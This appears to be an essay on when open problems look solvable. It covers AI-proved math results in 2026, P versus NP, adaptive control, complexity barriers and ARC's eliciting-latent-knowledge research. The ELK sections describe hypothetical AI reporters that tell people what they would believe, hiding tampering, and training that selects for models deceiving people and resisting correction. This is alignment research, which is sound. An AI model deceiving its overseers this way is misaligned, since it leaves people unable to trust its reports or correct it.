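Experts have also been confident without near misses or comparable evidence. The exponent of matrix multiplication, $\omega$, measures how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers grows with $n$. The method taught in school takes about $n^3$ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about $n^{2.81}$. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says that for decades he heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that $\omega$ was 2. He was skeptical because he knew of no strong argument for 2 or for anything larger. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4.

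Researchers sometimes guess whether a result is the best possible from how neat its number looks. An ugly number is a fairly good sign that a better result exists, but a neat one is weak evidence that none does. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) compares several cases. By August 2026 the best known upper bound on $\omega$ was 2.371177, which nobody would expect to be the final answer. About two months later it was replaced by 2.25, which looked more plausible and turned out to be right. The even neater value of 2 was wrong. For a version of the Traveling Salesman problem, two researchers independently found a fast algorithm in 1976 whose route is never more than 1.5 times the shortest. Opinion was divided about whether anyone could do better until 2020, when Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered the factor of 1.5 by about $10^{-36}$.

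In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch says that if nobody had improved on 2.25 for a month or so, he would have started to think it was optimal. He admits it never occurred to him that someone might prove that it was. He compares this to trisection, which people believed to be impossible long before they had any idea what a proof of impossibility would be.

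### Two views of P versus NP in late 2026

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) is a rare record of an expert revising a probability estimate as results came in. Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97% and lowered it to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. On 24 November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, he raised it to 96%.

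These changes are larger when expressed as odds. Going from 97% to 95% lowers the odds from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1, so Aaronson was treating the fall of ETH as about 1.7 times as likely if P equals NP as if it doesn't. Going back up to 96% corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in the other direction. Both factors seem reasonable, because an algorithm that barely beats exhaustive search is still far from a fast one, and a proof about algebraic formulas leaves the question open for ordinary computation.

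The day after he settled on 96%, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His credence that the statement is true had hardly moved all autumn, but the work on matrix multiplication had completely changed his expectation of a proof. He had never expected a proof that $\omega$ is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof that P differs from NP.

On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that P differs from NP and that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He added that he would be happy to be wrong about either. He thinks nobody has a good approach, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on a trip to the moon.

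A commenter named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days, so anyone confident that AI will fail would also have to be confident that people would fail for centuries. His example was the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, which could once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians eventually found one using techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

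Patrick's objection is good, but it assumes that this kind of AI research would be as varied as centuries of human research. If a thousand AI systems all try similar ideas, they are like the ten people who tried the same one. Fortnow could also say that the problem needs ideas from a subject that doesn't exist yet, but that is as general as his complaint that a proof must defeat every algorithm, and the proof about matrix multiplication had to defeat a very large class of methods too. A credence of 96% that P differs from NP seems well supported, but after this autumn's record, near-certainty that no proof will come for decades doesn't seem justified.

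### Success rates when AI attempts thousands of problems

People rarely publish failed attempts, so success rates on open problems used to be guesswork. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many others it had tried. A writer at Understanding AI guessed the success rate was at most 1–5%.

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that, for the October release, the model attempted about 4,000 research problems and produced results on 372 of them (9.3%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted.

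For a problem on which the model failed, 9% is a reasonable first guess at $F$. Someone who had thought the problem 70% likely to be solvable should now think it about 68% likely. $F$ should be a little higher than 9%, because the 9% is a share of all the problems attempted, including any that have no solution. If only 70% of the 4,000 were solvable, $F$ would be about 13%, which would lower the new credence only slightly, to about 67%.

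The differences between problems matter more. A problem that closely resembles the ones the model solved deserves a higher $F$ than one in a field where it solved nothing. The amount of effort matters too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly price this at $100 to $1,000. They also mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%. The two success rates differ by a factor of five, so they cannot both hold for open problems in general, and the choice of problems presumably explains much of the gap.

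How often conjectures turn out to be false also matters to a researcher who hopes to prove one. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A mathematician starting on a proof should probably allow at least one chance in five that the statement is false. The figure for unsettled conjectures could be lower, because a counterexample is often easier to find than a general proof, so false conjectures may get settled sooner.

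Past human failure is also hard to interpret without knowing how hard people tried. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised this question about early AI successes on *FrontierMath*, its benchmark of unsolved problems. In July 2026, an AI found a counterexample to a question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Mathematicians at Imperial College London discussed it over lunch, and one of them, according to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, took the ease of finding it as evidence about the earlier human effort. A question can be famous for decades even though very few people have seriously looked for a counterexample.

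### What ten years of AI failure would show

Gasarch asks whether it is safe to assume that known techniques cannot solve a problem if AI has failed to solve it for ten years. He answers "probably not", because AI may not make every connection between different parts of mathematics in ten years, or ever. AI companies may also stop working on mathematics, since mathematicians with open problems are not a large market.

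The formula applies to this question if $p$ is the credence that known techniques are enough. If $p$ starts at 0.5 and ten years of AI work had a 0.95 probability of finding a solution using known techniques, if one exists, failure lowers $p$ to about 0.05. If that probability was only 0.5, failure lowers $p$ to 0.33. Gasarch's second reason matters here because ten calendar years may include only two years of serious attempts.

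There is good evidence for his first reason. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different part of mathematics. Two of OpenAI's October solutions used it, on problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer had known the trick for years and had used it in unexpected places himself. If someone who uses the trick inventively can miss such connections, an AI can miss others.

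Showing that known techniques can't solve a problem doesn't settle whether a solution exists. An example is the problem of finding the fewest colors needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 using a network of 1,581 points, which others later reduced to 509. The obvious next step was to look for a larger network that needs 6 colors, though one may not exist.

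Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected OpenAI's improvement to come from a clever search for such a network. The model instead proved that if 5 colors were enough, there would also be a 5-coloring with a certain regularity, called weak measurability. It then proved that no such coloring exists, so at least 6 colors are needed. Mathematicians had studied regular colorings before, but nobody had used them to prove a result about all colorings. Years of failing to find a network would have been very little evidence about the number of colors needed, because the failure could have been due to the search itself.

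Gasarch contrasts a long history of failed attempts with a barrier result, which is a proof that a class of methods cannot settle a question. The proof covers every way of using those methods, including ways nobody has tried, so it can rule the methods out, which no number of failed attempts can do.

### How long conjectures stay open

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it 167 years later, in November 2026, with internal Claude models. The exponent of matrix multiplication took 57 years from Strassen's algorithm, the exponential time hypothesis stayed open for 27, and the unique games conjecture for 24. The average of these times would be a poor guide to a typical conjecture, because problems solved in a month don't become famous.

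The same bias affects any list of open problems, even a complete one. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems every year. Ninety take one year to solve, nine take fifty years, and one has no solution, though nobody can prove it. After a century, 90 of the quick problems are open, along with 450 of the slow ones and 100 with no solution. The unsolvable problems were 1% of those posed, but they now make up about 16% of the list. An old open problem is therefore more likely to be unsolvable than a new one, even if people chose both equally well.

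Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi. Most are not worth attention, and some are too easy or "too impossible" for anyone to learn from trying them. Mathematicians list a problem partly because progress on it looks possible, so the success rate on listed problems will be higher than on problems in general.

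With those biases in mind, djbinder's count gives a rough base rate for famous problems. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. In spring 2026, a forecast based on the earlier rate would have underestimated the chance of a solution in those six months by a factor of more than sixty.

Even problems labelled "open" may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed. Fixing a list in advance and waiting to see which problems are solved avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody can add a problem after it has been solved. *How much has discovery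 accelerated?* (2026) does this with existing lists such as Hilbert's and Ben Green's 100 open problems, but acknowledges that the measure is crude.

### Why these rates transfer poorly to alignment

There are several reasons not to use the 9% from OpenAI's October run as $F$ for AI alignment or any other difficult engineering problem.

A mathematician can usually recognize a solution. Many of the October proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Epoch AI includes only problems whose answers a program can check. It says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and checkers take so much work to write. Alignment researchers have no such check for their whole problem. They do not agree on what would count as a solution, and passing every test is not enough. The update formula works only if everyone can tell whether an attempt failed.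 In alignment, an attempt may appear to succeed when it hasn't, and then nobody makes the update.

Mathematical attempts are also cheap and harmless. A model can try 4,000 problems, fail at 90% of them and try again next month. An attempt to align a very powerful AI system might cost billions of dollars, and if it failed badly there might be no second attempt. So researchers may never make enough attempts to calculate a success rate, and most of those they do make will be on weaker systems.

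"Solvable" also means different things in mathematics and engineering. Either a proof or a disproof settles a conjecture, so most of the 4,000 problems probably had a solution in this sense. For an engineer who wants a device that meets certain requirements, a proof that it is impossible does not count as a solution. The requirements can also change during the work as costs, opponents, and other technology change, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same since 1859.

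Parts of alignment may be closer to mathematics. If a researcher can reduce one of these parts to a precise conjecture, the recent success rates become relevant to it, but the reduction is difficult. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a September 2026 online discussion about bringing mathematicians into alignment research, one contributor doubted that it was feasible to simply point people at the parts he had in mind. The October success rate doesn't measure the work of making a vague problem precise, because OpenAI's model started with problems that other people had already stated.

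Without a good reference class, the estimate depends mostly on the starting credence. Suppose one researcher thinks alignment is 90% likely to be solvable and another thinks 30%, and both accept that the work so far had between a 5% and a 30% chance of solving it if a solution exists. Since that work failed, the first researcher's credence should fall to between 86% and 90%, and the second's to between 23% and 29%. They will still disagree about as much as before, and to get closer they would have to discuss why they started at 90% and 30%.

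## Looking for a solution and an impossibility proof together

Two researchers who disagree about whether a problem is solvable can start with the same work. They propose a solution, search for a case that breaks it, repair the proposal and search again. After several rounds, they compare the cases that broke their proposals. If the same structure keeps appearing, either the proposals are all missing some idea or the structure defeats every possible proposal. A general description of how the structure defeats them would be the start of an impossibility proof.

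Failed solutions can lead to an impossibility proof. In the halting problem, the construction that defeats one program for checking whether other programs halt also defeats every repaired version. Failed impossibility proofs are useful too. If the proof needs an assumption about all methods, a method that violates the assumption is a good candidate for a solution. Someone who works only on the proof may spend years trying to prove something false.

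### Morse's conjecture

Imagine steering a boat without knowing whether turning the wheel to the right turns the boat right or left. The simplest mathematical version is

$$\dot x = ax + bu,$$

where $x$ is the distance from the target, $\dot x$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the controller's command. The constants $a$ and $b$ are unknown, except that $b$ is not zero. If $a$ is positive, $x$ grows by itself unless the controller acts. The controller has to bring $x$ to zero.

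This is easy if $b$ is known to be positive. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) works through the rule $u = -kx$, where the gain $k$ grows at the rate $\dot k = x^2$. The system then follows $\dot x = (a - bk)x$, so $x$ shrinks once $k$ exceeds $a/b$. Nobody needs to know $a/b$ in advance, because $k$ keeps growing for as long as $x$ is far from zero. But if $b$ is negative, the same rule pushes $x$ away from zero, increasingly hard as $k$ grows. Reversing the rule's sign fixes this, but the rule then fails for positive $b$.

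In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that a controller has to know the sign of $b$, meaning that no single smooth rule works for both signs. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), the unknown sign had been an obstacle for many years. Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

We can see what was missing by writing the rule as $u = N(k)x$, still with $\dot k = x^2$, and trying different functions $N$. Every polynomial fails because it stops changing sign once $k is large enough, so for one of the two signs of $b$ the controller pushes the wrong way forever. Nussbaum's idea was to use a gain that keeps changing sign as $k$ grows. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) gives one such function for the case $a = 0$, $N(k) = k^2\cos k$. The cosine produces the sign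 changes, and the factor $k^2$ makes each swing stronger.

The proof that $x$ settles starts with the rate of change of $x^2$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2 = 2x\dot x = 2\big(a + bN(k)\big)x^2 = 2\big(a + bN(k)\big)\dot k.$$

If $x = x_0$ and $k = 0$ at the start, integrating gives

$$x^2 = x_0^2 + 2ak + 2b\left(k^2\sin k + 2k\cos k - 2\sin k\right).$$

If $k$ grew without limit, the term $2bk^2\sin k$ would eventually outweigh all the others. That term takes large negative values whichever sign $b$ has, so the right side would be negative at some point. This is impossible because the left side is a square, so $k$ is bounded. Since $k$ is the integral of $x^2$, that integral is finite. The rate of change of $x$ is also bounded, so $x$ cannot keep making brief jumps away from zero and must tend to zero.

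With $a = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $b = 1$, $x$ rises to about 2.3 and then falls to zero as $k$ approaches 2.8. If $b = -1$ instead, the controller first acts in the right direction but too weakly, then acts in the wrong direction, and $x$ rises to about 7.1 before falling to zero as $k$ approaches 6.1.

Nussbaum's method needs the average of $N$ from 0 to $k$, as well as $N$ itself, to reach arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The function $k\sin k$ swings ever more widely, but its integral, $\sin k - k\cos k$, grows only about as fast as $k$. If $a$ is twice the size of $b$, the term $2ak$ always outweighs the integral's contribution, and $x$ grows forever.

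### Why engineers dislike the solution

A controller that finds the right direction by trying both will sometimes push the wrong way. The system then moves away from its intended path until the command reverses, as *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) explains. In the example with $b = -1$, the error first grew sevenfold, which could destroy an aircraft. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) notes that this overshoot appears in almost every paper on the method. It also cites a 2019 counterexample in which the existing functions fail for some systems with several inputs or with a $b$ that changes over time.

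Tryphon Georgiou and Malcolm Smith showed that the controller can also fail when the real system has fast dynamics that the equation leaves out, such as a short lag in the motor that carries out the command. *Logic-based switching finite-time stabilization with applications in mechanical systems* (2020) reports simulations in which a controller that switches direction when its error measure rises too far had less overshoot and used less effort than Nussbaum's method, which became highly unstable in one case.

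An outside disturbance can make $k$ grow without limit even when the sign of $b$ is known. Berger and colleagues give an example with $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and a disturbance that gradually approaches 3. The rule $u = -kx$ still brings $x$ to zero, but $k$ equals $3\big((1+t)^{1/3} - 1\big)$ at time $t$. With Nussbaum's function, if $k$ grew without limit, the command would keep reversing forever.

Morse asked only whether $x$ eventually reaches zero. An engineer also cares how far $x$ travels on the way, and Nussbaum's proof gives no useful bound on that distance.

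### Builder and breaker in AI alignment

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a similar procedure for AI alignment. *My research methodology* describes how he alternates between proposing a training method and looking for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story, even an unlikely one, rules out the method. He also rules out methods that would make an AI uncompetitive with unsafe ones. When every method fails, he tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible, which he counts as a second way to succeed. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

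ARC's main example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations, even though people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

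The research proceeds as a game with two roles, and one person can play both. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a case in which the trained model gives a clearly wrong answer to a simple question, although it has the information to answer correctly. The builder can then repair the strategy or argue that the case could not happen.

The builder's first proposal is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

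The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the simple cases used for training, the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers. If a convincing fake later replaces the diamond, the human simulator will answer that the diamond is still there.

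Christiano and colleagues consider several repairs and how each could fail. Someone operating the vault could label tricks that a viewer would miss, but the reporter could simulate a more careful viewer. AI assistants could teach people more science, but the predictor might still have learned things that nobody could discover with reasonable effort. Training could penalize complicated reporters, but translating the predictor's picture of the world might be more complicated than simulating a person if that picture is very different from ours.

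Another repair penalizes reporters for using results from late in the predictor's computation, because the predictor finishes the video only at the end. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and decides later whether to take the diamond. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. The reporter with the lowest penalty would use the early result, so it would report what people will believe instead of whether the diamond is safe.

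In most of these cases, simulating a person is easier for the model than translating honestly. A proof that this can happen under every training strategy would show that worst-case ELK is impossible. A reliable way to make honest translation easier would be the idea still missing from a solution. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their penalties could handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure that there was any fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that worst-case ELK was solvable.

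Breakers make mistakes too. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in atomic detail. The story was inconsistent because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it, but the original difficulty came back when he made the simulation less detailed. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how good a story had to be, Christiano replied that he treats one as plausible until proven otherwise, "so I have a pretty low bar". Breaking many proposals by that standard is therefore only weak evidence that no proposal can work.

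### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to handle every counterexample described so far, so that a breaker would need a new one. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. ARC received 197 proposals in all, and its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

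Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round. One of his winning ideas involves a robber who slides a screen in front of the camera, twice as fast on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of video, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the world is almost the same as on the previous attempt. Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers jump like this. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but may completely change its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

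Other entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by looking for a model of human behavior inside the reporter. ARC answered that training might produce a scrambled simulator, whose inner workings reveal nothing useful. Other proposals limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. ARC said its counterexample to some of these had "identical structure" to the case of the robber who rigs the camera first.

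The contest produced fewer than 197 independent attempts, because many entrants had similar ideas, which surprised ARC. ARC had also already considered most of the approaches. The counterexamples shared an assumption that ARC supplied, that human simulation could be much simpler and faster than honest translation. Their similarity shows that nobody found a way around this assumption, but not that it is true of real AI systems.

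### ARC's research in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to analyze a model's computations to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes the goal as finding estimators that don't rely on untested behavior resembling tested behavior. Such an estimator could reveal a danger that no test had triggered.

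Much of the recent work concerns the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that such an estimator can always do at least as well as running the network on sample inputs when the network's weights are random. ARC has an algorithm that does better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure to the weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand how to describe that structure in even one nontrivial example. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, an attempt to recognize when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, and the researcher says he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

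The scrambled simulator from the contest is still a problem. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training could scramble a network in this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Because that approach is probably impossible, ARC plans to watch the network during training instead and record each structure as it forms. Nearly five years after the ELK report, ARC has neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that there isn't one.

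### Does the worst case rule out too much?

One objection is that this method discards training strategies that would work well on the AI systems people actually build. ARC says in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that its counterexamples may never arise in practice. Training a reporter on easy questions might be enough to make it honest.

Christiano mainly replies that a strategy that works on today's models may fail soon after AI surpasses people, when there may be little time to find another. He also thinks the worst case may be easier to study, because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail takes less time than running an experiment, and he can use simple imaginary models as test cases. If he fails, he expects to have at least found some hard cases that practical researchers can watch for. He does not want theory to replace experiments, and gives about a 50% chance that there are no big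 theoretical insights to find and only empirical work will matter.

Those are good reasons to search for a worst-case solution, but not to reject a practical method that fails only in far-fetched cases. Such a method could still reduce the risk while the search continues. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* separates the game from the worst-case requirement. A builder can argue that a method will probably work, and the breaker then has to find a failure likely enough to matter.

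An unlikely case deserves more weight if something selects for it. Pérez-Acle's random programs were usually easy to check, and the hard ones came from someone trying to defeat the checker. Training could select for deceptive neural networks without anyone intending it, because it rewards models for looking good to people. If fooling people is an effective way to look good, failures that would be rare among random networks may be common among trained ones.

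Another objection is that "plausible story" is too vague for a theorem. Christiano answers that cryptographers also began by telling stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into formal definitions. ELK does not have such definitions yet, so nobody can prove that it is impossible in general.

### Signs that a problem may be impossible

One sign that a problem may have no solution is that every repair creates the same failure somewhere else. In adaptive control, every polynomial gain that worked for one sign of $b$ failed for the other. This looked like the beginning of a proof of Morse's conjecture, but polynomial gains failed because they eventually stop changing direction, which not every gain does. Before treating a repeated failure as evidence of impossibility, a researcher should try to identify the property that causes it and look for a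 method without that property.

It is also a bad sign if a solution would yield something considered impossible. If the impossibility is proved, and the proof allows the same tools and covers the same cases, the problem has no solution. Often one of these conditions is missing. For example, a subexponential algorithm for coloring $n$ points in a network with three colors, so that linked points always differ, would have given one for 3-SAT. That would have contradicted the exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. This seemed a good reason not to look for such an algorithm, but in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The same algorithm also solves the coloring task in subexponential time, because the task can be written as a 3-SAT problem with three variables per point, one for each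 color.

People may also suspect a problem is impossible when they cannot solve even a weaker version of it. A proof that the weaker version has no solution would show that the full problem has none, because any solution to the full problem would also solve the weaker one. Failed attempts to solve the weaker version are much less informative. For example, the rule $\dot k = x^2$ could not always bring $x$ close to zero while keeping the gain bounded under a disturbance, even with no deadline, so demanding a deadline too might have seemed pointless.

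Since the early 2000s, though, engineers have met that stronger demand with funnel control. The designer chooses limits on the error that narrow over time, for example requiring it to stay below $\varepsilon$ from time $T$ onward, and the controller keeps the error within them. The old gain could only increase, while a funnel controller raises its gain as the error approaches the limit and can lower it afterwards. Berger and colleagues point out that the theory assumes commands can be arbitrarily large, which is not true of any real motor.

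## Using proofs that a method cannot work

No polynomial gain solves Morse's steering problem. This is a small barrier result, because it rules out a class of methods without ruling out a solution. A researcher who knew it in 1983 could have stopped trying polynomials and rejected any claimed solution with a polynomial gain without checking its algebra. She would also have known that any gain that works keeps changing sign.

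Many claims that a method cannot work have no proof. Gasarch distinguishes papers that remark informally that "our methods cannot be extended" from papers that define a class of methods and prove that it fails. The informal remark may only mean that the authors ran out of ideas. For P versus NP, complexity theorists have proved three formal barriers: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization. Aaronson, in *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought*, counts them among his field's "mathematically-sophisticated justifications for failure".

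### Relativization

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers one kind of yes-or-no question in a single step, however hard the question is. $P^A$ and $NP^A$ are the versions of P and NP in which every program can consult an oracle $A$. A proof relativizes if it still holds when every program in it gets the same oracle.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found an oracle $A$ for which $P^A = NP^A$ and an oracle $B$ for which $P^B \neq NP^B$. A relativizing proof that P differs from NP would also prove that $P^A$ differs from $NP^A$, which is false. Similarly, a relativizing proof that P equals NP would also prove that $P^B$ equals $NP^B$, which is false.

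A suitable $A$ is an oracle that solves any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. That much memory is enough to solve every problem in $NP^A$, because a program can try each possible piece of evidence in turn and compute the oracle's answers itself. The oracle can therefore settle any such problem in one step, so having the evidence gives no advantage.

$B$ is a set of bit strings, and its oracle reports whether a given string is in it. The hard problem is whether $B$ contains any string of length $n$. This problem is in $NP^B$ because one query to the oracle can verify a proposed string. The construction of $B$ goes through the fast programs one at a time and makes each one fail. For each program, it chooses a large length $n$ that no earlier program queried, runs the program, and answers "no" to every query about a string of that length. If the program outputs that $B$ has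 no such string, the construction adds one that the program never queried; if the program outputs that there is one, the construction adds none. A program that takes $n^3$ steps can query at most a million of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, so there is always one left to add.

This construction is an example of diagonalization, the method behind the halting proof. It goes through a list of all programs and makes each one wrong at least once. Diagonalization also proves that computers can solve more problems in $n^3$ steps than in $n^2$. That proof uses a program that simulates each other program and gives the opposite answer, and the simulation works equally well if both have an oracle. This plain kind of diagonalization therefore relativizes, so it cannot settle P versus NP by itself.

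The relativization barrier depends on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to arguments that ignore how a computation works inside. Around 1990 Fortnow, Adi Shamir and others proved a theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak computer checks a powerful one by questioning it. Fortnow had earlier helped construct an oracle for which that theorem fails, so its proof does not relativize. This showed complexity theorists that they could get past the barrier, at least for other questions.

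Relativization is also a quick test of a claimed proof that P differs from NP. If every step still holds when every program in the argument can use the oracle $A$, the argument proves something false, so at least one step is wrong even without the oracle. Readers used a similar test in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a claimed proof based on the way solutions to random satisfiability problems form clusters. They pointed out that solutions also form clusters in XORSAT, where each rule requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. XORSAT is easy to solve with the school method for simultaneous equations, so clusters alone could not make a problem hard.

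### Natural proofs

In the 1980s many researchers turned to circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. If some problem in NP has no circuits of polynomial size, then P differs from NP. The usual strategy is to find a property that the hard function has but no function with a small circuit has.

This strategy worked for proving that small circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, which is whether an odd number of the inputs are 1. Fixing most of the inputs at random usually makes the output of such a circuit constant. Parity never becomes constant while any input remains unfixed, because flipping that input changes the answer. The useful property is that a function's output can still change after most of its inputs are fixed, whichever inputs and values are chosen.

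In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the properties used in the known proofs shared two features. A computer can test for the property in time polynomial in the size of the function's full table of values, and a random function has a reasonable chance of having the property. They called such proofs natural. The property used in the parity proof has both features. A function of 10 inputs has a table of 1,024 values and only 59,049 ways to fix some, all or none of its inputs, so a computer can check them all. With many inputs, a random function almost certainly has the property.

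Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions. Small circuits can compute these functions from a secret key, but the outputs look random to anyone without the key. If a natural property excluded every function with a small circuit, a test for that property would never accept a pseudorandom function but would often accept a truly random one. The test would therefore distinguish the two and break the cryptography. So if secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP lacks small circuits.

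That "if" is a hardness assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 did not overturn it. The barrier needs only some pseudorandom function that takes about $2^{k^\varepsilon}$ steps to break when its key has $k$ bits, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, however small. The algorithm that refuted that hypothesis is much too slow to contradict this.

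A proof can avoid the barrier by using a property that is rare among functions or hard to test for. Diagonalization avoids it by constructing one function that disagrees with every program on a list, which proves nothing about most other functions. The parity arguments avoid the relativization barrier by using the circuit's internal structure. The obvious next idea was to combine methods so that each would get past the barrier that stopped the other.

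### Algebrization

The proof about interactive proofs used arithmetization, which replaces logical operations with polynomials. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x+y-xy$. These agree with logic when the variables are 0 or 1, but anyone can also evaluate them at other numbers. At $x=2$ and $y=3$, "$x$ or $y$" equals $-1$. This has no logical meaning, but it contains information about the whole truth table. For any function $f$ of two variables, the polynomial's value at that point is

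$$2f(0,0)-3f(0,1)-4f(1,0)+6f(1,1).$$

Researchers combined arithmetization with diagonalization to prove circuit lower bounds that avoid both earlier barriers, though only for classes believed to be much larger than NP. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved that this combination could not settle P versus NP either. They let some programs consult an oracle's polynomial version as well as its ordinary yes-or-no answers. The main theorems from arithmetization remain true in this setting, a property Aaronson and Wigderson call "algebrizing". But P and NP coincide with some oracles and differ with others, as in the 1975 result.

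Algebrization needs no hardness assumption, but it depends on a definition. Aaronson and Wigderson had to choose which programs get the polynomial version of the oracle, and other researchers later proposed different choices. A proof that settles P versus NP must use some fact about computation that fails when programs can query such an oracle. This is a useful clue but a vague one, because it does not identify the fact.

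### Williams's lower bound

Ryan Williams made good use of these clues in 2010. He studied circuits with a fixed number of layers that can also contain counting gates, which check, for example, whether the number of true inputs is divisible by 6. Although these circuits look weak, nobody had been able to prove that any problem in NEXP requires large ones. NEXP is a much larger version of NP in which the evidence for a "yes" can be exponentially long.

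Williams first found an algorithm that decides whether a counting circuit ever outputs "true" slightly faster than trying all $2^n$ inputs. Then he supposed that every problem in NEXP had small counting circuits. In that case, a small circuit could also produce any requested bit of the exponentially long evidence for a "yes" answer. A program could guess this circuit and use the fast algorithm to search all the evidence for an error. It could then finish some computations in noticeably fewer than $2^n$ steps. But an older theorem, proved by diagonalization, shows that those computations need about $2^n$ steps even with guessing allowed, so some problem in NEXP has no small counting circuits.

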